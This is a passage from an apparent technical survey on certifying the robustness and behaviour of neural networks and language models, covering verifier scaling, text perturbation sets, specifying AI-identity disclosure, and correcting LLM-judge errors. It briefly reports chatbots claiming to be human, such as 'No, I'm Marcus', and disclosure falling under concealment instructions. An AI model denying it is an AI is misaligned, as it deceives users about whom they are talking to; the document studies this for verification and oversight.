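The 77 tasks probably remained open because the bounds were too loose to prove the property within 100 seconds, even with branching. The size of the weights cannot be the reason, because the weights of a 76,000-parameter network take about 0.3 megabytes and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, interval bounds widen in proportion to ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ depends on the absolute sizes of the weights. In their two-input example, each layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Two layers give (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range doubles every two layers, while the intervals double at every layer. After 80 layers, the intervals would be 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times too wide.

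Linear bounds avoid this loss, but every unstable ReLU, product of uncertain values and softmax adds error that later layers can enlarge. In the Yelp tests by Shi and colleagues, going from two layers to three halved the certified radius. If every further layer halved it again, the radius would drop below one ten-millionth by the 23rd layer.

This is a rough extrapolation from very small models, and newer methods such as BuFFeT, tested on models with up to six layers, lose less with depth. Still, language models with 70 billion parameters typically have about 80 layers.

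### Memory

A verifier needs memory for the network's weights and for the coefficients of its linear bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread this load over several graphics processors.

The first, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients. On the network with about 1.07 billion weights, it cut peak memory from 26.8 gigabytes on one processor to 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. Its drawback, described earlier, is that it loses precision in deeper networks.

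The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, leaves the bounds bit-for-bit unchanged. Each processor stores a slice of every weight matrix. The processors assemble a full matrix only when the computation needs it, then delete it. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide, fully connected networks. The saving is smaller because every processor still holds the bound coefficients in full.

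A simplified formula shows the limit of this approach. Take a network with d layers of h neurons each, and let C be the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. With P processors, the number of stored values is roughly

one processor: (d + C)h²
each of P processors: (d/P + 1 + C)h²

For d = 4 and C = 4, the formula gives 8h² values on one processor and 7h² on each of two. Adding more processors never brings the number per processor below 5h². The measured savings were larger than the formula predicts, probably because a single processor also has overheads that the formula leaves out.

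Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that when the verifier also optimizes slopes and uses branch and bound, the memory bottleneck is the slope variables rather than the weights, because each case has its own set of slopes. They leave that problem to future work. Their experiments included a complete proof for an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers, but they did not test any transformers.

### Worst-case complexity

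Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete because such a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose the variables a, b and c must each be 0 or 1, and one condition of the puzzle is "a is 1, or b is 1, or c is 0". The expression

ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if the values violate this condition and 0 if they satisfy it. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second expression checks each variable:

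a − ReLU(2a − 1)

This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero. A verifier that quickly answered every such question would also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and no known algorithm can do that.

VNN-COMP has a benchmark of 100 networks built on this principle from random puzzles with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four tools settled all of them. NP-completeness makes it unlikely that any method is fast on every network, but it can't be used to predict how long a particular trained network will take.

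Verifying transformers in general is at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks. A transformer adds the output of each attention layer to that layer's input, so an attention layer whose value weights are all zero changes nothing, and the rest of the transformer can be an ordinary ReLU network. Softmax also introduces exponentials, so the problem is no longer piecewise linear. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the exact difficulty for networks with smooth activation functions is still an open question.

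Recurrent networks can face a stronger barrier. Bollig's lecture notes cover the undecidability of their emptiness problem, which is to determine whether a network accepts any sequence. Undecidable means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every such network, however long it runs.

Results of this kind depend on idealizations such as sequences of unlimited length. A deployed language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, and it computes with numbers of limited precision. In principle, a computer could try every prompt, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try in practice.

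### What more hardware would change

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times the size of the competition's vision transformers and about 500 times the size of VGGNet16. More hardware would help most with memory. In the test with 1.07 billion weights, the verifier's memory use peaked at about 25 bytes per weight. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.75 terabytes, or 37 of the 48-gigabyte processors that Vorobyov and Ilyushin used, which is a small cluster by AI companies' standards.

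Attention would increase the memory needed considerably. Suppose the model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, a typical width for a model of this size. One matrix of bound coefficients between two positions then takes about 270 megabytes. Fully backward bounds need a matrix for each pair of positions, so a text of 1,000 tokens could require about 270 terabytes for a single layer. A verifier can compute the matrices in portions to save memory, but this takes more time.

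More hardware helps much less with looseness and worst-case complexity. A larger machine computes the same loose bounds faster, but it can tighten them only by examining more cases. Each level of splitting doubles the number of cases, so doubling the hardware allows one more level in the same time. A billion times as much hardware would add about 30 levels, while a 70-billion-parameter model has more than a million neurons for every token it reads.

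## Which changes to the input a certificate covers

Even with unlimited computing time, a verifier can prove only the property in its specification. For a text classifier, the specification must define a perturbation set, which contains the changed versions of a sentence that should keep the original label. Researchers have mainly used four kinds of set, each of which omits some changes that a reader would call harmless and can admit others that alter the meaning.

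### A ball around a word's embedding

Most of the transformer verifiers described above use a ball around the embedding of one or more words. Liu and colleagues define it for a sentence with embeddings X₁, …, Xₙ and a chosen set D of word positions. The perturbation set contains every X′ with

‖X′ᵢ − Xᵢ‖ₚ ≤ ε for each i in D

while the other words stay as they are. The subscript p selects the type of distance.

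The ball has as many dimensions as one embedding if D contains a single word, and n times as many if D contains all n words. In the second case, the number of real sentences in the set grows exponentially with n. If each position has k alternative words within reach, the set contains (k + 1)ⁿ real sentences.

Liu and colleagues argue that a certified ball relieves the concern about synonym attacks within it, which is true for every synonym whose embedding lies within ε. But the ball may be too small to contain any other word, or large enough to contain words that are not synonyms. As La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) point out in *The King is Naked*, embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, so "good" and "bad" are often close together. A classifier of film reviews could therefore pass the robustness check while wrongly giving both words the same label.

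La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also note that a proof for the ball covers every real word inside it. However, a single point in the ball that corresponds to no word can make the proof impossible, even if all the real words are safe.

### Lists of synonyms

A second approach starts from words instead of distances. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, give each word xᵢ a list S(x, i) of allowed substitutes, which includes the word itself. The perturbation set is

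{x̃ : x̃ᵢ is in S(x, i) for every position i}

Each list contains at most eight substitutes. They come from an embedding space that keeps words with opposite meanings far apart, and a language model filters out substitutes that would make the sentence implausible.

The size of the set is the product of the lengths of the lists. With four options per word, a sentence of 10 words has about a million versions and one of 20 words about a trillion. The film reviews in the IMDB dataset had a median of 10³¹ versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A verifier can't check so many versions one by one. Sampling from a prompt distribution avoids this enumeration but gives only a statistical certificate.

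Jia and colleagues instead draw a box around the embeddings of each word's substitutes and apply interval bounds. In each coordinate, the box runs from the smallest value among these embeddings to the largest. If three synonyms have the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), the box is the square from 0 to 2 in both directions. It includes the corner (2, 0), which is not the embedding of any of the three. To make the box fit more tightly, Jia and colleagues train an extra layer that rearranges the embeddings.

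"Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions" also trains the classifier to keep the interval bound on its worst-case loss low. On IMDB, the resulting models labelled 75% of reviews correctly when attacked with word substitutions, compared with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on added altered examples. All of these were simple networks without a transformer's stacked attention layers.

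Synonym lists cover many word swaps at once, but they miss typing errors, added words and changes of word order. They can also include too much, because swaps that are harmless one at a time may change the meaning when combined. Even single swaps can matter for a model that writes text. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) found that synonymous terms in the prompt can significantly change the generated text.

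### Character and token edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. For a text S and a limit of k edits, the perturbation set is

{S′ : d_Lev(S, S′) ≤ k}

For a fixed number of edits k, this set grows much more slowly with text length than a set of synonym combinations does. A text of 100 characters in an alphabet of 30 symbols has 2,900 versions with one replacement, up to 2,930 with one insertion and up to 100 with one deletion. Doubling the length roughly doubles the number of one-edit versions and quadruples the number of two-edit versions.

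Interval bounds still fail for a single character replacement, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. The replacement could occur anywhere, so the box must allow every character at every position and therefore contains every text of that length. Insertions and deletions are a further problem because they change the length of the input. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes a tighter enclosure for replacements, but according to Abad Rocamora and colleagues it can require tens of thousands of runs of the network's first layers for one long text.

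Their own method, LipsLev, limits how much a single edit can change the classifier's output. Let g(S) be the lead of the correct label over another label. Multiplying together a limit for each layer gives a constant G with

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d_Lev(S, S′)

The label is therefore safe for at least g(S)/G edits, rounded down. If the lead g(S) is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6. Computing this bound takes one run of the network, and LipsLev was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

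On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier's label was correct and certified against one edit for 38.80% of texts, and against two edits for 13.93%. The method works for convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring characters in fixed windows, but not yet for transformers. *CERT-ED* (2024) also uses edit distance, but gets its certificates by classifying randomly shortened copies of the text.

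Even a perfect certificate for two character edits would cover little more than typing errors, because most rewordings need dozens of edits. A single edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "the film is not good" becomes "the film is now good".

### Regions around paraphrases

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) covers rewordings by working with the embedding of the whole sentence. It tests this approach on two classification tasks. The first is to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The dataset for this task contains 6,800 questions and remarks, half of which call for disclosure. The second is to recognize medical queries so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice.

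Their software tool, ANTONIO, carries out the first steps and prepares the task for a verifier. The full pipeline has five steps.

1. **Perturb.** The tool generates altered versions s₁, …, s_b of a sentence s. Some contain typing errors ("Are you a rboot?"). Others repeat, delete or reorder words, or change the tense. For complete rewordings, it uses language models such as Polyjuice and Vicuna.
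2. **Embed.** A sentence encoder, itself a transformer, turns each version into a list of numbers E(s).
3. **Enclose.** The tool draws a hyper-rectangle, a box in many dimensions, around the embeddings.
4. **Train.** During training, a search looks inside each box for points that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier learns to label them correctly.
5. **Verify.** A verifier tries to prove that every point in the box gets the same label.

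Formally, the box consists of all points x with

minᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxᵢ E(sᵢ)ⱼ for every coordinate j

where i runs over the original sentence and its altered versions. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the embeddings, would fit more closely. But the cost of computing one for p points in m dimensions grows with p^(m/2). For seven sentences in 30 dimensions, that is 7¹⁵, or almost five trillion.

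Rotating the data first is a way to get a closer fit with less computation. If three embeddings lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the ordinary box around them is a square of area 4. After a 45-degree rotation, the points lie along one axis, and the box shrinks to a line segment.

Unlike the other sets, this box has the same number of dimensions whatever the sentence's length. Its size depends on how far apart the encoder places the altered versions of the sentence. It can cover a rewording that shares hardly any words with the original, but only if the encoder places that rewording inside the box.

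### The embedding gap

Most points in a box in embedding space correspond to no sentence, and nobody can list all the sentences whose embeddings the box contains. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term for a subtler problem, in which a box contains the embedding of a sentence with the wrong meaning.

In their example, one of Vicuna's rewordings of the message "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. The rewording's embedding may still lie in the box around the original message, and it must if the tool used the rewording to draw the box. When it does, a correct proof that every point in the box gets the label "asks about identity" also guarantees that the classifier mislabels Vicuna's sentence.

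Casadio and colleagues measured how often this happens by counting the boxes that contained an altered version of a sentence from the opposite class. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 boxes for questions about identity contained one, and none of the boxes for medical queries did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a shortened form of "Are you a chump?"

These low numbers are not conclusive, because the measure counts only sentences that started out in the opposite class. It leaves out faulty rewordings of genuine identity questions, like the one from Vicuna. Such rewordings appear to be common. Two annotators examined 50 of Vicuna's rewordings from the identity dataset, and one judged the label wrong for 20% of them, the other for 24%. They often disagreed about which ones, so the exact share is uncertain.

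One remedy is to discard any rewording whose embedding differs too much in direction from the original's. With the smallest encoder, this removed a third of Vicuna's rewordings of identity questions, and the share of boxes that the verifier could prove rose from 15.9% to 21.9%. But the filter relies on the same encoder used to build the boxes, so it will keep a rewording with a different meaning if the encoder places it close to the original.

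### The trade-off between proof and coverage

Casadio and colleagues use two measures to compare regions. Verifiability is the share of regions in which the verifier can prove that the label never changes. Generalisability is the share of newly generated altered sentences whose embeddings lie in at least one region. The table gives both measures for classifiers without robust training, with ERAN as the verifier. The cubes extend by ε in each direction from a single sentence's embedding.

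| Regions | Identity: proved | Identity: new sentences inside | Medical: proved | Medical: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around altered versions | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

The share of successful proofs doesn't measure how many new sentences those proofs cover. That share was high for the smallest cubes, but on the medical task they contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. The larger cubes contained many more, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them.

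Boxes around altered versions did better on both measures than the larger cubes. For identity questions, the boxes and cubes had almost the same average volume, so the shape must have made the difference. For medical questions, the boxes were about 200 times larger by volume than the cubes, and ERAN still proved ten times as many boxes as cubes.

The figures for new sentences count all regions, including the many that ERAN could not prove. A later experiment counted only sentences inside proved regions. With the best combination of training and filtering, the verifier Marabou proved 21.9% of the identity boxes, and those proved boxes contained 21.7% of the altered sentences. For medical queries, the figures were 73.5% and 70.6%. The two shares nearly match in both cases, as one would expect if each box contained the altered versions of its own sentence and few others. Proofs about the boxes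 may therefore provide little information about questions that differ from everything in the dataset.

Training the classifier on difficult points inside the identity boxes built from word changes raised Marabou's success rate on those boxes from 11.7% to 45.1%, while test accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.4%. Adding altered sentences to the training data did not help and usually made the boxes harder to verify.

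The verifier also mattered. For one medical classifier and one set of boxes, α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the boxes, Marabou 82.2% and ERAN 57.4%. The encoder mattered even more. With two larger encoders, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou never proved more than 25% of the medical boxes. These encoders spread the altered versions of a sentence much further apart, so the boxes were far larger.

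### The safeNLP benchmark

In 2024, Casadio and colleagues used ANTONIO to create safeNLP, the first language benchmark in VNN-COMP. A sentence encoder with fixed weights converts the text into 30 numbers in advance. The benchmark's network passes these numbers through a layer of 128 neurons and computes two scores. It has 4,226 parameters.

The benchmark has 1,080 specifications. Under the competition rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the time limits for one benchmark can total at most six hours, so each specification gets at most 20 seconds on average. CORA and nnenum, two verifiers that did not enter the vision transformer benchmark in 2025, were able to enter this one, and did, because its network has no attention layers.

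The verifier therefore checks only the small classifier, not the language model that produces the embeddings. The smallest encoder that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters, about 5,000 times as many as the classifier. A certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the same label to every list of 30 numbers in a certain box. It doesn't limit how far changing a letter or word can move a sentence's embedding, so a harmless typing error could still move the embedding out of the box. Ruling this out would require computing bounds through the encoder's attention layers.

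Casadio and colleagues deliberately chose a small network. They note that α,β-CROWN can handle tens of millions of parameters, while even BERT has about 110 million. They doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the size of language models. Instead, they propose placing a verified classifier in front of a chatbot as a filter. If the filter classifies a query as medical, it passes the query to a simple program with fixed answers.

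They also tested whether a chatbot could do this job by itself, by telling Vicuna to give a fixed reply to any question about its identity. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed questions and false alarms, was 55%, compared with 93% for a small trained classifier. Vicuna said it was human at least five times. Current models are much more capable than Vicuna, so the comparison is weak evidence about them. The filter also has the advantage that some of its behaviour is proven, but the proof does not cover the chatbot's answer to a query the filter lets through.

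### Robustness to linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska object to both the shape of the perturbation sets and the idea of robustness itself. They argue that researchers copied the idea from image recognition and that, for language, it covers only a narrow range of skills. A classifier might be robust to every synonym swap in "the movie was good" and still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller", or give the same answer when adding "not" should change it.

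They propose testing whether a model can handle a linguistic rule, such as negation or sarcasm. A rule generates a set of new sentences with known labels from an original one. Let p be the model's usual accuracy and p′ its accuracy on the new sentences. The model is semantically robust to the rule if

average of p′ ≥ p − τ

for a small tolerance τ. The correct label may change from one sentence to the next, as long as the model follows the change.

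To test this, they trained small networks on film reviews and gave them sentences made from templates, such as "This thriller movie is not very bad". The networks labelled about 90% of ordinary test sentences correctly but only 40% to 48% of the negated ones, slightly worse than guessing.

Training for robustness with interval bounds gave no consistent improvement. Accuracy on negation rose from 38% to between 47% and 50% in convolutional networks, but accuracy on sentences with mixed praise and criticism fell from 47% to below 30% in fully connected networks. This fall did not recur on a separate collection of sentences, so it may be smaller without the templates. BERT reached 79% on negation without any robust training. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its extensive pretraining was the main reason.

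Regions around paraphrases answer part of this criticism, because they start from whole sentences rather than distances between words and can include complete rewordings. They also keep verification's strict standard that the property must hold for every point in the region. Semantic robustness is defined using an average, so a model can satisfy it and still misread some of the sentences.

Everything in a region must have the same label. A region can include both an identity question and its negation, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still calls for disclosure. But negation reverses the label of a film review, so the original and negated sentences need separate regions that do not overlap, even if the encoder places the sentences close together. Casadio and colleagues left negation out for medical queries because it made the correct label unclear.

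Both approaches also require someone to know the correct label for each generated sentence. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define their rules using an idealized judge who rejects unsuitable sentences. Their templates approximate this judge because the designers fixed each template's label in advance. Paraphrases written by a language model may not have the intended label, and people can check only a sample of them.

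## Which properties of generated text can be stated

A perturbation set defines only the input side of a specification. For a chatbot, researchers also need a way to state which properties the generated text must have. The requirement that a chatbot say it is not human when asked illustrates the options.

### The disclosure duty in EU law

The European Union's AI Act places this duty on providers, the organizations that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. According to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system" by the first interaction at the latest. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that they are interacting with AI, or to some legally authorized uses in criminal investigations. It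 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists a short grace period, but only for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content.

The requirement to disclose when asked comes from guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in July, not from the article itself. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but providers must also ensure disclosure whenever somebody asks the system about its nature or is likely to be confused about it. An on-screen notice is part of the interface design, but a verifier would have to check the answer to a question because the model generates it.

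### A margin between two labels

The version closest to classical verification checks the question instead of the answer. For the identity classifier of Casadio and colleagues and a box B of sentence embeddings, the property is

s_identity(x) − s_other(x) > 0 for every x in B

where the two terms are the classifier's scores for its two labels. If the software answers every question in the box with a fixed, truthful reply, the user gets the right answer.

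However, the formula does not cover the reply. If the software passes the question to a language model instead, the proof holds whatever the model answers, including "I'm human".

### A limit on the next token

A language model's output can enter the specification through its next-token probabilities. Suppose the user asks "Are you human?" and the model should almost never begin its reply with "Yes". For a limit δ, the property is

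P("Yes" | x) ≤ δ for every x in B

where x now stands for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. This can be turned into a condition on scores. Softmax divides e^(s_Yes) by a sum that includes e^(s_No), so the probability of "Yes" is at most e^(s_Yes − s_No). It is therefore enough to prove

s_No − s_Yes ≥ ln(1/δ)

For δ = 1%, the score of "No" must exceed the score of "Yes" by at least 4.6. This is a linear inequality, so bound propagation can handle it if the model is small enough.

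The property covers only the first word of the reply. A model could satisfy it and still lie by answering "Of course I am!", or violate it with a truthful answer such as "Yes, people often ask me that, but I'm an AI". The right first word also depends on the question. If the user asks "Are you a bot?", the lie begins with "No". *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark by the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example "No, I'm Marcus — just a regular guy".

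### A test on the whole response

To judge what a reply means, the specification has to refer to all of it. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this with an oracle Φ, a deterministic test that reads a finished response r and returns true or false. For disclosure, the property is

Φ(r) = true for every response r that the model can give to prompt x

where Φ is true if the response says that the speaker is an AI. The wording and the position of the disclosure no longer matter.

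The oracle's designer still has to decide what counts as disclosure. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into explicit disclosures, ambiguous replies and claims to be human. A reply such as "I'm here to help with your account" would satisfy a ban on claiming to be human, but not a duty to disclose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a generic reference to an "assistant" is not sufficient disclosure.

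A specification must also define which prompts the property applies to. Gausen and colleagues distinguish questions about identity, such as "Are you a human?", from questions about a role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?". In their scheme, a system must answer the first kind truthfully but may play along with the second. *RealityTest* showed 784 people an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked directly. Others were indirect, such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?". A specification limited to direct questions omits these, although the person asking may well be confused in the sense of the guidelines.

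### From every response to a probability

The words "every response" cause a more basic problem. A model draws its reply token by token, so the probability of a response with tokens t₁, …, tₙ is

P(r | x) = P(t₁ | x) · P(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Softmax makes every token probability positive, because e^s is positive for any score s, so the product of these probabilities is positive too. If "I am human" takes three tokens plus an end token, and each has a probability of one in a thousand, the model gives this reply once in a trillion draws on average. That is enough to make the universal statement that the model never gives this reply false. The same argument works for every model that samples from its full distribution, so the universal property cannot distinguish models that often give the reply from models that almost never do.

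The usual replacement adds up the probabilities of all acceptable responses and requires the total to reach a threshold p:

P(Φ(r) = true | x) = sum of P(r | x) over all r with Φ(r) = true ≥ p

In their experiments, Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if this total is at least 0.9. A much higher threshold would be appropriate for a widely used chatbot. Even with p = 0.999, a chatbot that receives a million identity questions a day could give up to a thousand unacceptable answers daily.

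Universal statements remain possible if the software restricts sampling, for example by always picking the most probable token, blocking certain phrases or sending a fixed reply. But proving such a statement for every prompt is still difficult. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can query a model but not inspect it may need to try every input a universal claim covers before it can prove the claim. There are far too many prompts to try them all.

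Researchers can also replace "every prompt" with a probability, by drawing prompts from a stated distribution. It then matters whether the threshold applies to each prompt or to the average. An average disclosure rate of 99% could mean that the model fails in one out of a hundred responses to every prompt, or that it always fails on one phrasing in a hundred, so that a user who happens to choose that phrasing never gets the disclosure.

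The phrasing of a question strongly affects whether a model discloses that it is an AI. *RealityTest* put direct identity questions written by real people to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The models' disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, but the phrasing of the question accounted for more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model (18%). A guarantee of "at least 95%" therefore means little unless it specifies the prompt distribution.

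### Conversations and actions

The duty to disclose lasts for a whole conversation. Let uₜ be the user's message and rₜ the reply at turn t. The property becomes

P(for every turn t: if uₜ asks about identity, then Φ(rₜ) = true) ≥ p

Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express the condition inside the brackets as "always, if asked, then disclosed". A chatbot that admits to being an AI at first and denies it ten turns later violates this version, which is also harder to satisfy. If each answer were acceptable with probability 99%, independently of the others, a user who asked ten times would get ten acceptable answers only about 90% of the time.

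Turns in a real conversation are not independent, because each reply depends on the conversation so far. The user's messages do too, so the probability is undefined until someone specifies how users behave. Replies also depend on the instructions a company gives its chatbot. In *RealityTest*, a single instruction to conceal the AI's identity reduced disclosure to below 30% even in the best models. A certificate that leaves out such instructions does not apply to a chatbot that receives them.

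An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as email, needs a property of its actions. For the messages m₁, m₂, … that it sends, one version is

P(for every t: if mₜ goes to a person, then mₜ discloses the AI and its principal) ≥ p

The principal is the person for whom the agent acts, and the Commission's guidelines require the agent to disclose who that is as well. This formula covers people who never asked anything, such as a hotel clerk who receives a booking request. But it may be impossible to tell from the text of an email whether a person or another program will read it. The guidelines therefore require disclosure wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, which is a sensible legal standard but hard to turn into a test. Researchers have begun to certify properties of this kind. Wadhwa and colleagues cite existing statistical certificates for conversations of several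 turns and for agents' choice of tools.

### Four kinds of oracle

All the versions that judge whole replies or messages rely on an oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues use three kinds in their experiments. Their privacy oracle looks for any of 3,294 email addresses in the response. Their code oracle is a static analyser, which searches code for patterns known to be insecure without running it. Their toxicity oracle is a trained classifier that flags any text scoring at least 0.5. They also mention a fourth kind, a language model that judges the response according to written instructions.

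The table applies each kind to disclosure, with invented examples of how it could go wrong.

| Oracle | What it decides | Could wrongly accept | Could wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Whether the reply contains "I'm an AI" | "I'm an AI researcher called Marcus" | "You're talking to a language model" |
| Static analyser | Whether an agent's email script adds an AI notice | A notice in white text on a white background | A notice that the mail server adds later |
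| Trained classifier | Whether the reply resembles labelled disclosures | A human persona chatting about AI | A disclosure in an unfamiliar language |
| Language-model judge | Whether the reply meets written criteria | A vague hint that the criteria allow | A disclosure buried in a long role-play |

People can predict the errors of string matches and static analysers by reading their rules. The errors of classifiers and language-model judges are harder to predict, so researchers measure them against human labels. The judge in *RealityTest*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed closely with people on 305 replies, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.895.

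High agreement with one set of human labels does not establish what the criteria for disclosure should be. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) instructs its judge to count a phrase like "I am pattern matching" as disclosure and to favour disclosure in unclear cases. *RealityTest* accepts only unambiguous statements. Under the Commission's guidelines, merely referring to the underlying technology is not enough. The same reply could therefore pass one test and fail another, even if both judges follow their instructions perfectly.

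### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose a certificate establishes that a judge flags at most 1% of a model's responses as violations. Let c be the share of true violations that the judge catches, f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags, and v the true violation rate. The flagged share j is then

j = c·v + f·(1 − v)

and solving for v gives

v = (j − f)/(c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this 1978 correction in its equivalent form for accuracy. If the judge catches 80% of violations, raises no false alarms and flags 1% of responses, the true violation rate is 0.01/0.8 = 1.25%. With false alarms, the true rate would be lower, because some of the flagged responses would be acceptable. So if the false-alarm rate is unknown, the true rate can be as high as 1.25%.

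The 80% is an estimate. If people identify 50 violations and the judge catches 40 of them, a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 67% to 89%. If the judge catches only 67% of violations, the true violation rate could be 1.5%. To find 50 violations at a true rate of about 1%, people would also have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen responses.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into the certificate by requiring a lower flagged share when there are fewer human labels. Their formulas also show why false alarms matter when violations are rare. To certify a true rate below 1% with a judge that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, the flagged share must be below 2.78%, even before any allowance for uncertainty. A model with no violations would have a flagged share of 2%, so the test has to distinguish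 2% from 2.78%. Feng and colleagues prove that with a poor enough judge, it is better to use the human labels alone. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to plausible ranges, which makes estimates from few labels more stable but slightly biased.

The correction also requires the judge to catch 80% of violations on the prompts that the certificate covers, and a rate measured on other prompts may not hold there. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) cite an analysis of three judges that graded agents on web tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. These figures are for successes rather than violations, and length may not be the only cause of the drop. But if a judge's catch rate for violations fell from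 80% to 18%, a flagged share of 1% would be compatible with a true violation rate of 5.6%.

In a simulation with four agents, Ameur and colleagues corrected every agent's success rate with the same average error rates. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions. When people checked a random sample of each agent's own runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. For a disclosure certificate, the equivalent would be to have people read a random sample of replies to the certified prompts.

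### Guarantees relative to an oracle

These errors raise the objection that the guarantee is only as good as the oracle. Even if a proof shows that Φ is true with probability 99.9%, the chatbot may still mislead people if Φ is a bad test. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the oracle, but reply that benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) use the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle undermines those methods too.

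This is a good reply to anyone who prefers automated testing, but it is less convincing to anyone who prefers tests in which people read the responses, because a reader can notice a kind of failure that the oracle's designer never thought of. Narrowing a bound from one percentage point to a tenth of a point is also of little use if the judge misses a fifth of the violations.

The objection is more serious for some properties than for others. Searching a text for 3,294 listed addresses is almost the same as checking whether it reveals one, so a proof about the search nearly proves the property. The gap between what is checked and the property is wider for disclosure, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a hint counts as disclosure. It is wider still for harmfulness, which Wadhwa and colleagues say has no complete formal specification.

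## Certificates from random perturbation and filtering of prompts

An oracle needs only a model's output, not its weights, and several groups have built certificates that work the same way. They put a simple procedure around the model, such as a vote or a filter, and prove a property of the combination. The model can be of any size, but the guarantee holds only while the procedure is in place. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can remove an external filter.

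### Voting over random copies

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label. If nearly all the copies get the same label, a small change to the input can't change enough labels to alter the result. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee of this kind for images with random noise on every pixel. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and certified for 49% of images against changes with an L2 distance below 0.5. No other certified method worked on ImageNet at the time.

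Nobody can add a little noise to a word, but software can delete words at random. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, delete each token independently with probability q. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. A random copy loses all r of them with probability qʳ, and what remains is a text that the original could have produced just as easily. The attack can therefore affect at most a share 1 − qʳ of the copies. If the correct label gets a share μ of the votes on the original text, its share after the attack is at least

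μ − (1 − qʳ)

Suppose q is 0.9 and μ is 0.95. With five replaced words, the attack can affect at most 41% of the copies, so the correct label keeps at least 54% of the votes and wins. With six, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, below a majority, so the certified radius is five words. The same radius covers insertions and deletions, because removing the edited words from both texts leaves the same words.

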